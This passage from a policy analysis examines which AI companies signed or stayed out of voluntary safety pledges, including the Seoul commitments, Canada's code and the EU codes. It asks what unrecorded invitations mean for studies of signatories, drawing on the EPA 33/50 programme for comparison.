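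Freedom-of-information law did produce a list of organizations invited to a later event, a San Francisco conference about the signatories' safety frameworks. In September 2024 somebody asked the British technology department how it was choosing guests. The UK government's *Response* (2024), the department's first reply, came within a week. The department explained that the main audience was staff of the signatory companies, with researchers in related fields second, and it withheld individuals' names as personal data.

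The requester then asked for organizations only. This time the UK government's *Response* (2024) listed more than forty, including Hugging Face and Scale AI. The department mistakenly introduced them as "signatories to the commitments", which could mislead readers into thinking that Hugging Face had signed.

The exchange took 17 days. A similar request asking which companies the department had approached about the pledge by May 2024 might settle several of the cases below, though officials could find grounds to withhold commercial or diplomatic correspondence. There seems to be no published answer to such a request.

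### Which Bletchley guests signed

Fourteen of the sixteen signatories, all except G42 and Zhipu, had been on the Bletchley guest list. That count includes the Technology Innovation Institute, which Britain had listed under academia.

Attendance at the smaller meeting on the second day predicts who signed much better than the full guest list does. All nine companies at that meeting, counting Google and DeepMind as one, signed in Seoul. Only four of the other 30 industry guests did (Cohere, IBM, Naver and Samsung). Some of those 30 were trade bodies or auditors with no models to make commitments about, so the rate among developers was higher than four in 30, but the gap is still very large. It looks as if officials began with the companies they were already talking to about testing and then approached others, although no one has confirmed this.

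Outside China, the prominent developers that came to Bletchley but did not sign at the launch were Adept, Aleph Alpha, Databricks, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI. Officials knew of all seven in late 2023, because they invited them to Bletchley. Their status is unknown because no public record shows that anyone offered them the text in 2024 or that any of them turned it down.

Nvidia, Salesforce and Stability AI had signed the White House commitments in September 2023, so a general dislike of pledges is unlikely to explain their absence. The restriction to the most advanced models may be a better explanation, since officials could have decided that Stability AI or Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, had nothing advanced enough for the promises to cover. But officials can't have applied that test strictly, because they accepted IBM and Samsung, and few people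 would have ranked those companies' models among the most advanced in May 2024.

Hugging Face was now missing from two pledges whose organizers plainly knew about it. This could have been a policy, or American and British officials could both have thought of Hugging Face as a website for sharing models and so never asked it to join.

Attendance at the Seoul summit is no better a guide to who was asked. The participants list, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes three companies that did not sign (LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Tencent) and leaves out two that did (Inflection and Zhipu). Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* places LG AI Research and SK Telecom at the ministers' session on May 22, a day after the governments announced the signatories. Their attendance is very little evidence of whether they had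 seen the pledge beforehand, and their status is also unknown.

*Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements* reports that 14 companies made a second promise in Seoul, to collaborate with governments and each other on AI safety, and that six of them had not signed the stricter commitments on risk thresholds. It is unclear whether those six refused to sign them or were never asked.

### The additions of February 2025

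On February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit began, the British government added four companies to the Seoul list: Nvidia, the Californian startup Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. The update log in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records only that "additional organisations" had agreed. MLex (2025) reported the change that day and asked the technology ministry for comment, but the ministry did not respond. It is therefore unknown whether officials approached the four companies or the companies asked to join.

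The timing is compatible with both. Officials would have wanted new signatories before a summit, and a company planning to appear in Paris might have wanted to arrive as one. The newcomers signed only days before the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025. Magic and Nvidia were among them, but MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu were not.

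The additions show that the list was not final. This slightly weakens the excuse that a missing company was never asked, since it could presumably have written to the ministry. But there were no published conditions for joining, and a company could not know whether the ministry would say yes.

### The Chinese developers

British officials emphasised Zhipu's signature. In their announcement they advertised "representation from the US and China, the world's two biggest AI powers", and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, welcomed "better representation across the globe". Zhipu, a startup that ranked third among China's suppliers of language models to businesses, was the only Chinese signatory.

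Scott Singer, who studies China's AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, was less impressed. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), he called most Chinese companies "conspicuously absent" and argued that the commitments would be of limited use if one of the two most important countries for frontier AI stayed largely outside them. Neither government seems to have replied to this criticism. When asked about signatories in July 2025, a British minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that she expected them to stand by their agreements and that the government's AI Security Institute was in discussions with all major developers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She did not mention recruiting more signatories.

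Singer also provides the only direct evidence about invitations. He writes that the creators of the commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, when they realized how much they needed those companies. But he doesn't name the companies, identify a source or say how the companies responded.

He offers this as a reason to think that the companies did not necessarily lack interest. Perhaps he meant that the approach came too late, since a company that was approached and did not sign would otherwise seem less interested than one that nobody approached. Under the Seoul text, companies are to set their thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and a large Chinese company may well have wanted its government's approval before signing a pledge organized by the UK and South Korea. A few weeks might not have been enough to get it. A late approach would also fit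 with the idea that officials began with the second-day group at Bletchley, which had no Chinese members.

Only Zhipu signed in May 2024, so if Singer is right that officials approached more than one Chinese company, at least one other had the chance to sign and did not. Unless that company gave a reason that has gone unnoticed, its absence is unexplained. Outsiders can't tell which company it was. It could be Alibaba or Tencent, but it could equally be MiniMax or 01.AI, which signed nine months later.

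The table shows where eight Chinese developers appear in the public record, including the list for a Chinese pledge of December 2024.

| Developer | Bletchley guest list | Seoul participants list | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | No | No | Signed May 2024 | Signed |
| MiniMax | No | No | Signed February 2025 | Signed |
| 01.AI | No | No | Signed February 2025 | Signed |
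| Alibaba | Yes | No | Not signed | Signed |
| Tencent | Yes | Yes | Not signed | Signed |
| Baidu | No | No | Not signed | Signed |
| DeepSeek | No | No | Not signed | Signed |
| Moonshot | No | No | Not signed | Not signed |

None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had been on either summit's list. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern among Western companies. All three signatories were startups, while the two Chinese companies that had been listed were very large, so perhaps small companies could decide faster or had more to gain from being associated with the other signatories. With only five cases, the pattern could also be chance.

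Of the companies that did not sign, Tencent is the most likely to have had the chance, because it took part in the summit where the governments announced the pledge. Alibaba had been a guest at Bletchley. According to MLex, both had invested in MiniMax, and Tencent and companies linked to Alibaba had backed Zhipu, so both almost certainly knew about the pledge by the time MiniMax and Zhipu had signed it. It is not known whether either Tencent or Alibaba was invited to sign.

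There is even less evidence about Baidu and DeepSeek. Neither was on a guest list, and nothing public connects either of them with the talks, so the status of both is unknown. Baidu was a large and well-known developer, so it would be a little surprising if officials looking for Chinese signatures had not thought of it. Singer described DeepSeek as "previously little-known" in January 2025, after its new model had made it famous. The organizers could easily have overlooked it in May 2024, and its later prominence is not evidence that they considered it.

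### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

On December 24, 2024, seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments launched by China's AI Industry Alliance. The alliance has close ties to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), one of the industry ministry's think tanks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Tencent signed, as did the three companies that are now on the Seoul list. According to the English text in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), the other ten were 360 Security, Ant, China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business.

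The signatories promise to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure the hardware and software their systems run on, disclose what their models can and can't do, and carry out safety research. A company that signed this probably doesn't reject safety pledges in general.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the Chinese commitments closely mirror those made in Seoul. Singer also found some identical wording and thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. Much of the resemblance is to the list of existing good practice that opens the Seoul text, which repeats the eight promises of the White House pledge almost item by item. The Seoul and Chinese texts both include red-teaming (expert attempts to make models misbehave), reporting a model's limitations, and using AI to help solve the world's greatest problems.

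The Chinese text is less like the Seoul text in the part that was new in Seoul. Chinese signatories agree to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which sounds something like a threshold, but they don't promise to publish a safety framework by a set date or to abandon a model whose risks they can't reduce. The Chinese text is more demanding elsewhere. It has fuller provisions on data and infrastructure, including encryption and regular penetration testing, and it mentions safety measures for open-source projects, which the Seoul text does not.

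Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive at a time when Beijing wanted to show that it was embracing AI. If so, the same concern could have kept Alibaba or Tencent off the Seoul list, and the missing promise would be a clue that they refused. But Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI signed both texts, so Beijing's attitude, whatever it was, did not prevent those three from accepting the thresholds.

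A signature in China is also weak evidence of what a company would have done in Seoul. A Chinese company may find a text from a body close to its own ministry easier to agree to, and much harder to turn down, than one from two foreign governments. Concordia AI reports that CAICT followed up by asking signatories to send details of their safety teams and testing data by March 15, 2025, and cited the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic as references.

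The gap between the two texts later narrowed somewhat. In July 2025, CAICT and other Chinese institutions released an extended version of the Chinese text that added international cooperation and the prevention of frontier risks (汪, 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*).

The alliance called its seventeen companies the "first" to sign, which implies that it expected more, but it did not explain in the text how it had chosen them. A company's absence from the Chinese list is therefore as hard to interpret as its absence from the Seoul list. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes a conference in June 2024 at which the heads of four Chinese startups discussed the dangers of advanced AI. Zhipu's chief executive pointed out that his company had signed in Seoul. The head of Baichuan compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs because it could cause human extinction, and the head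 of Moonshot raised the possibility that a model could have its own intentions. Neither Baichuan nor Moonshot signed in Seoul or joined the first group in China, and it is unknown whether anyone asked them.

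## Pledges open to any company and refusals on record

An open call in effect asks every eligible company, so it would hardly matter whether anyone had approached Moonshot or Baichuan. In the formula from the first section, *a* is then 1, the term for developers that nobody asked is zero, and every eligible company that did not join counts as having refused.

A company can leave an open pledge unsigned without having refused it. It may not have heard of the pledge, may still be debating it internally, or may think the text doesn't apply to anything it sells.

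Four pledges launched between September 2023 and July 2025 were formally open to any company. Two of them, Canada's code and the EU's code for general-purpose AI, each drew a public refusal from the head or a senior officer of a large company.

### Canada's code of September 2023

In Montreal on September 27, 2023, Canada's innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced a voluntary code for generative AI that took effect immediately, according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne launches voluntary code of conduct* (2023). The code (Government of Canada, 2023) covers organizations that manage the operation of a general-purpose generative system as well as those that develop one, so the bank CIBC and the payment company Mastercard could sign it.

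A reporter asked Champagne whether he also wanted Microsoft and Amazon to join. "It's an open code," he replied in an interview with Hemmadi (2023), in *Champagne on Canada's role in global AI policymaking, and Shopify CEO's snub*, but he said the government had started with Canadian companies. Foreign companies with operations in Canada were also welcome. The launch list, which included Cohere, Coveo, Ada, OpenText and BlackBerry, was therefore closer to a closed invitation list than the word "open" suggests. In March 2025 six more organizations joined 40 earlier signatories, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). The list still had 46 names in June 2026.

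None of the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments is among the 46 on the Canadian list. Cohere, IBM and Salesforce, from the second White House group, did sign. The Scale AI on the list is a different organization from the American company of that name. The code has been open for nearly three years, so Google and OpenAI almost certainly had the chance to sign, but none of the seven seems to have given a reason for not signing.

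One possible explanation is what the code requires. Developers of publicly available systems promise to describe the types of data they trained on, which the White House pledge did not require, and to have outsiders audit a system before release. The code also lost some of its purpose, because Champagne had presented it as a stopgap until Parliament passed a binding AI law, and that bill died before the 2025 election, as the law firm MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada* recounts. But the list of signatories doesn't show whether a missing company objected to the audits or just never got round to signing.

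Shopify, which sells software for online shops and was then Canada's largest technology company, is the exception. On the morning of the launch, its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote on social media that he would not support the code. He called it another case of "EFRAID", short for "existential fatalistic risk from AI delusion disease", a phrase the Meta scientist Yann LeCun had used to mock fears about AI. Champagne had not seen the post when Hemmadi read it to him. He replied that he liked Lütke, that his own job was to protect the public interest, and that whether to sign was "a decision for him to take".

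Lütke wrote that he would not *support* the code, which is slightly different from saying that Shopify would not sign it. But he ran the company, which was plainly eligible because it had launched features based on generative systems, and Shopify is still not listed as a signatory. It seems fair to treat this as a stated refusal.

His reason for the decision is not entirely clear. The code is mostly about bias, labelling, security and keeping records of incidents. Little in it depends on a belief in existential risk, so his complaint seems to be about the mood in which the Canadian government wrote it. The Logic reported that Shopify later asked governments not to pass new AI laws, which suggests that the company objected to AI rules more generally.

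### The AI Elections Accord of February 2024

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, technology companies agreed to work against deceptive AI-generated content in elections. The conference's list of signatories includes Meta, TikTok and X, as well as LG AI Research, which did not sign in Seoul.

The page gives a contact address for companies that want to sign but lists no conditions. The organizers seem not to have been strict, since they accepted Arm, which designs chips, and Intuit, which makes accounting software. They probably would not have turned away Apple or Midjourney, but neither is on the list. Midjourney's absence is more interesting because it sells an image generator and the accord was about false pictures of candidates.

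Hugging Face is missing from this list too, but this time there was an address it could write to about signing. Its absence therefore counts as not signing, for unknown reasons, and the same is true of Apple and Midjourney. The only evidence about the three companies is the list and the address, and none of them appears to have commented.

### The EU AI Pact of September 2024

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but most of its duties were to apply later. In the meantime, the European Commission collected voluntary pledges from companies to start early. The Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced the first signatories on September 25, from fields including banking, healthcare and aeronautics. The companies agreed to prepare for compliance, to look for systems that the Act might class as high-risk, and to teach their staff about AI. Silicon Republic's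 *More than 100 companies voluntarily sign EU AI Pact* reported that there were 116 signatories and that more than half had made further promises, such as labelling AI-generated content.

The European Commission says its AI Pact is open to all stakeholders. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed at the start, but Apple, Meta, Mistral and X did not. The Commission has since counted more than 230 companies in the pact.

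Journalists quickly reported these absences as decisions. Cuthbertson (2024), in *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact*, wrote that the two companies were among several to "reject" it. The European Audiovisual Observatory described Apple, Meta and X as sceptical of the EU's AI laws and said they had decided not to sign. The companies' own statements don't support such strong language. Apple had given no reason, as AppleInsider noted, and Meta had told reporters that it did not rule out joining later, so it had declined only for the time being.

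Mistral, a French developer, was treated more gently than Meta. Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories* named both companies in the text but only Meta in the headline. The list showed no difference between the two absences, and Meta had at least answered questions about its own. Meta's earlier disputes with Brussels presumably made it easier to believe that the company had snubbed the pact. Thomas Régnier, a Commission spokesperson, was more careful than the headline writers, saying that the Commission urged every company to sign but that "they are entitled to make their own decisions".

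### The EU code for general-purpose AI

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025, has the clearest admission rule of the four. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders (World Internet Conference, 2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

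According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, any current or potential provider of a general-purpose model can sign. A senior executive fills in a form and sends it to a public e-mail address. There is no deadline, though the Commission asked existing providers to sign before August 1, 2025. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

The code is voluntary, but the duties it covers are required by law. Since August 2, 2025, every provider of such a model on the European market has had to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. A signatory can show that it meets these duties by following the code. A company that doesn't sign must find other means of doing so, report them to the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) and explain why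 they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

A company that refuses to sign the EU code still has all its legal duties and gives up only one way of proving that it fulfils them, whereas refusing a pledge with no law behind it, such as the Seoul commitments, leaves a company with no duty under that pledge. So refusing the code doesn't show that a company is unwilling to assess its models' risks. It may think it can satisfy the law more cheaply by another route, or that signing would commit it to things the law does not require.

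### Meta's refusal

Meta gave the second of those reasons when its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced its refusal on July 18, eight days after the code came out. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, reported that he also said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He raised the concerns of European chief executives who wanted more time to comply. He said the overreach would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back companies that wanted to build on them.

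This refusal is clear, but in the statement that Kroet quotes, Kaplan did not name a measure that exceeded the law, so an outsider can't check his complaint against specific clauses. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the code is adequate, meaning that a company that follows it complies with the Act. That doesn't settle the complaint, because a code can be sufficient for compliance and still include measures that go beyond the law.

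The official response was mild. EU sources told TechInformed that companies could decide for themselves whether to sign, but that those that didn't would have to show in other ways that they met their obligations. The Commission's published terms set out the same position in more detail. Critics saw these terms as pressure to sign. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, and that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta's refusal is some evidence against the charge of force, because a large American company thought it could accept the consequences of staying out.

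### xAI's partial signature

On July 31, 2025, xAI announced that it would sign the chapter on safety and security, but it did not sign the other two. The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported xAI's explanation that the rest of the law and the code contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach".

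The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists xAI separately from the full signatories and states that the company must show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. xAI therefore signed one chapter and is on record as refusing two.

Because companies can sign the chapters separately, outsiders can see roughly what xAI objected to. It signed the safety chapter, which was written for the most dangerous models, and refused the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta's refusal is also more informative, because it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did thirteen days later. Either Meta objected to all three chapters, or it saw too little benefit in signing just one.

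Some of the full signatories were unenthusiastic too. Google agreed to sign but warned that the Act could have unintended consequences. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI made its signature conditional on the AI Board approving the existing version and launched a campaign for European business. Because OpenAI has so much to sell in Europe, its signature is weak evidence that it likes the text.

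### The Chinese developers

TechInformed noted in August 2025 that the first list of signatories included no company based in China. The Commission's September 2026 list had none either, and all eight Chinese developers discussed in connection with Seoul are missing from it. Three of them, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had accepted risk thresholds in Seoul, so a general dislike of safety promises is unlikely to be why they haven't signed the European code.

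None of the eight seems to have explained this publicly. The label "unexplained non-signature" fits Alibaba well because the Act applies to foreign companies that sell their models in the EU, and Alibaba has customers there. Siemens, for example, is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software, according to Zhang Ying's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). The label is less useful for a developer with no business in Europe, which would gain little from signing the code.

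Zhang suggests that Chinese companies hesitate because either choice could hurt them. Signing European codes to expand there might prompt Beijing to restrict the export of a company's most advanced models, while staying out means higher compliance costs and less influence over the rules. This is plausible, but it is a commentator's account of the companies' position, and Zhang was writing mainly about a different code, on marking AI-generated content. About 190 organizations had signed that code by the end of July 2026. The only Chinese signatory Zhang identified was the computer maker Lenovo, which had also signed Canada's code.

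According to its FAQ, the Commission publishes the names of signatories "that agree" to publication, so in principle a company can sign the code and still be missing from the list. A large developer would have little apparent reason to accept the obligations and decline the publicity, but even this absence needs some confirmation from the company or the AI Office.

### What changed by December 2026

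On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or request that it withdraw a model from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A provider that fails to prove compliance therefore risks much more than it did when Kaplan made his statement. Meta had still not signed. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, called it the "notable exception" among leading Western laboratories.

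Meta did sign the code on marking AI-generated content, as the European Commission (2026) announced that summer. Independent experts drafted that code too, and it is also a voluntary way to comply with a binding part of the Act, so Meta was not refusing European codes on principle. It may well have objected to the specific demands of the 2025 text, since labelling images is a smaller burden than managing systemic risks. Meta also helped start the American accord of September 2026, so it did not object to every pledge about frontier AI. *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (Euronews, 2026) contrasted that accord with the EU's approach.

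The list of signatories has become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 companies at the launch, and the newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reported 29 in early 2026. By September there were 21 full signatories plus xAI. Accexible, for instance, was on the European Commission's list in April but had gone by September. The Commission's page doesn't explain the change. Some companies may have withdrawn, or officials may have removed signatories that turned out not to provide a general-purpose model. The latest list alone doesn't show whether a missing company left or never joined.

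In November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, although both are full signatories, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Whether open calls also select

Open calls arguably favor some companies over others too, though less visibly than invitation lists do. The EU code is meant for companies that provide models, so a company that only builds products on other companies' models has no reason to sign. According to Zhang, providers of fully open models without systemic risk are exempt from part of the law, so they also gain less from signing.

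Legal exposure probably matters more than scope. Signing gives a company with a large European business an easier relationship with its regulator, but offers almost nothing to other companies. The list therefore partly reflects who sells in Europe. If the American administration was right about pressure, some companies also signed more from fear of the regulator than from agreement with the text.

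Prior consultation also gives some companies a head start. Those that helped draft the European code had months to consider it before it was published, three weeks ahead of the requested signing date. In Canada, a public consultation began in early August 2023, according to the OECD (2026), and the minister was presenting signatories by late September. A company could finish its legal review by then if officials had called it in August, but not if it first read about the code on launch day.

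Language is less likely to have been a barrier, at least for large companies. Zhang's article, published in Chinese the day after enforcement began, discussed the Act's duties in detail, so Alibaba and DeepSeek almost certainly knew about the European codes. A small developer in Shenzhen or São Paulo may not have.

Given this objection, a list of signatories is a poor measure of what the industry thinks, even when any company can join. Open calls are still more transparent than closed ones. Anyone can read the scope of the EU code and the duties in the Act, and then estimate which companies had a reason to sign. With a closed call, the public has no comparable way to find out which companies officials contacted.

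### How many absences have an explanation

The table lists absences from the four open pledges discussed above. It counts xAI as absent from the EU code because xAI refused two of the three chapters.

| Pledge | Absent companies | Company commented publicly | No public comment found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's code | 8 | Shopify | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
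| AI Elections Accord | 3 | | Apple, Hugging Face, Midjourney |
| EU AI Pact | 4 | Meta (might join later) | Apple, Mistral, X |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | 10 | Meta, xAI | 01.AI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent, Zhipu |

Companies commented on four of the 25 absences, or 16%. Three of the comments were refusals, and the fourth, Meta's remark about the pact, was a postponement. The exact share means little because the 25 include only absences that reporters noticed or that stand out beside earlier lists. Counting every eligible company would bring the share close to zero.

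More than a dozen developers were missing from the White House or Seoul list at launch. None is on record as having had the chance to sign then, or as having explained why it didn't.

An open call therefore mostly shows whether a company had the chance to sign. In all 25 cases the company could have signed, or at least had an address to write to, but its motives are almost as obscure as before. Three of the four comments concern European pledges tied to a binding law, where a company's decision affected how the regulator would treat it and reporters had good reason to ask. Lütke was under no such pressure and simply wanted to say what he thought. If the White House had published a form in July 2023, it would be clear today that Hugging Face could have signed, but probably not why it didn't.

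## What studies of signatories measure and what recorded invitations add

Researchers tend to study the companies on an announced signatory list, because they cannot check whether a company kept a promise it never made. As a result, officials' unexplained choices about whom to invite also determine whose conduct outsiders examine, and such research leaves out both the companies that refused and those that nobody asked.

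In December 2024 the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, e-mailed Amazon to ask about its progress under the White House commitments and the AI Elections Accord. The center was preparing a report on "all signatory companies", so it had no reason to e-mail a company that had signed neither pledge. For an earlier article in MIT Technology Review, Melissa Heikkilä asked only the first seven White House signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied.

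### Scoring the sixteen White House signatories

The most thorough study of this kind is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang of Brown University and three colleagues. They divided the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the wording of the pledge. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if the researchers found one of its own documents showing that it met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

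The researchers used only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it kept the promise without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight promises required public reporting, so some companies may have kept more of them than their scores suggest.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 22.9% in the study's results but 17% in its abstract. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the introduction among eleven companies with zero. The next lowest average was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The highest average, 92.2% for watermarking, is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models got those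 points automatically.

Scores fell with each round of signing. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Apple, the only company in the third round, had about five months between signing and the cut-off date, while all the others had more than fifteen.

The first two rounds were less than two months apart, so time can't explain much of the gap between them. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the promises better. Inflection's score is consistent with that. It was the only first-round company outside the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of advanced AI, and none of the later signatories belonged either. Inflection signed on the same day as the other six companies but scored 36.7%, below the second group's average. It is only one company, but its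 score suggests that signing early did little by itself.

### What the scores leave out

The study covers only signatories, so it cannot show whether their 53.3% average is higher or lower than that of similar companies that did not sign.

Researchers could apply the same rubric to xAI or Hugging Face, since most of the indicators concern conduct that any developer could document. But comparing their scores with those of signatories would mix the effects of whom officials asked, which of those companies agreed, and what the pledge changed. If officials mostly approached companies with large safety teams, signatories would score higher even if the pledge had no effect. The gap would widen further if the companies that refused had the weakest practices. Separating these effects requires knowing which non-signatories refused, and nobody outside the talks knows that for the White House pledge.

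The researchers recommend that companies publish a report six months after signing, partly to clarify whether they changed anything because of the pledge. These reports would help compare companies' practices before and after signing, but they would not cover companies outside the pledge, whose practices may have improved just as much over the same months.

### How a scorecard treats a missing signature

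A scorecard can avoid part of this problem by choosing its companies differently. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, selected them by their models' standing on a public leaderboard, their continued investment and their region. The index therefore includes companies that signed few pledges, and one of its 37 indicators is participation in three of the pledges.

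It treats absences from the three pledges differently:

| Pledge | Entry for Alibaba and DeepSeek | What the entry allows for |
|---|---|---|
| G7 reporting framework | No submission, "Not based in G7 nation" | The company's location |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | "No public stance" | Silence, as distinct from Meta's "Declined to sign" |
| Seoul commitments | "Not Signed" | Nothing |

The Seoul entry is accurate, but it omits that nobody knows whether the two companies had the chance to sign at launch. A note such as "unknown whether invited" would have made this clear to reviewers. The institute evidently saw the need for such context, because it added a note about location to the G7 entry and gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge Chinese companies by Western assumptions.

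It is hard to tell how much a missing signature lowers a company's grade, because seven outside experts do the grading and the Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within each domain. The effect was probably small in the latest edition. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code and got a D- for information sharing, while Alibaba signed neither and got a D. Elsewhere, the four companies with no published safety framework (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu) scored slightly higher for having signed "relevant safety commitments", which for Alibaba and DeepSeek presumably means the Chinese pledge. One reviewer dismissed these commitments as "generic". A company that no convener approached has fewer chances to earn this credit.

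### The 33/50 programme

Three decades earlier, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did record its invitations to a voluntary programme. In 1991 it began asking companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury. The programme was called 33/50 after its targets of cutting national releases by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, from 1988 levels. Companies could set their own goals and leave without penalty.

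EPA knew which companies were eligible because the law already required manufacturers to report toxic releases to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. It wrote to the chief executives of the parent companies, starting with the largest polluters. In its final account of the programme, EPA (1999) reported how many companies it had contacted in each wave and how many joined. The percentages below are calculated from those counts.

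| When EPA made contact | Companies | Joined | Share that joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1991 (largest polluters) | 509 | 328 | 64% |
| July 1991 | 4,534 | 819 | 18% |
| July 1992 | 940 | 60 | 6% |
| January 1993 | 818 | 40 | 5% |
| January 1994 | 754 | 40 | 5% |
| Never contacted | 2,612 | 7 | 0.3% |
| All eligible companies | 10,167 | 1,294 | 13% |

These figures give the share of absent companies that had been asked to join, which no one can calculate for the White House or Seoul lists. Of the 8,873 eligible companies that stayed out, EPA had contacted 6,268, or 71%, and had never contacted the other 2,605.

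Even this record doesn't count the companies that wrote back to decline, so the 6,268 include both refusals and unanswered letters. The size of the first wave also varies between sources. An EPA announcement from the programme's first year gives 600 companies, of which 236 had made clear commitments. *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, a 1994 article in the magazine *Resources* by the economists Seema Arora and Timothy Cason, gives 555. EPA's final figure is 509, and it attributes the reduction to better mailing lists and mergers. The number of participants from that wave kept rising after the first announcement and ended at 328.

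### Which companies joined

EPA invited the largest polluters first and followed up with them most persistently, so the steep fall in participation after the first wave doesn't show that being asked early made companies more willing. Arora and Cason (1996), in *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, found that large firms with the greatest releases were the most likely to join. In their earlier article, they found that more intensive contact from EPA raised participation, as did an industry's advertising spending, which they took as a sign that the industry dealt directly with consumers.

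Fear of punishment should have mattered less, because EPA had given an assurance, quoted in Innes and Sam (2008), that a company would get "no special scrutiny if it elects not to participate", though companies may not have believed this. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, concluded that chemical firms joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid possible costs from liability and mandatory regulation.

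These motives make a simple comparison of participants with non-participants misleading. Because reporting to the inventory was compulsory, EPA could publish totals for both groups, including for the years before the programme. They give the following reductions in the 17 chemicals:

| Period | Participants | Non-participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–1990, before the programme | 20% | 7% |
| 1990–1995, during the programme | 55% | 36% |
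| 1995–1996, after it ended | 10% | 11% |

The companies that later joined were already cutting their releases almost three times as fast as other companies before EPA asked anyone to join. About a third of their total reduction between 1988 and 1995 came in the first two years, before the invitations, but it counted towards the programme's targets because the baseline was 1988. EPA also acknowledged that the largest reductions were in chemicals that the United States was phasing out under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

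### Using invitations to separate selection from effect

A record of invitations can help because a company doesn't decide when an agency writes to it. Suppose that two groups of companies are alike except that the agency invited one group earlier. If more of the early group join, and that group also cuts its pollution more, the programme is a plausible cause. In the simplest version of the calculation,

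effect of joining = (difference in average cuts) / (difference in joining rates)

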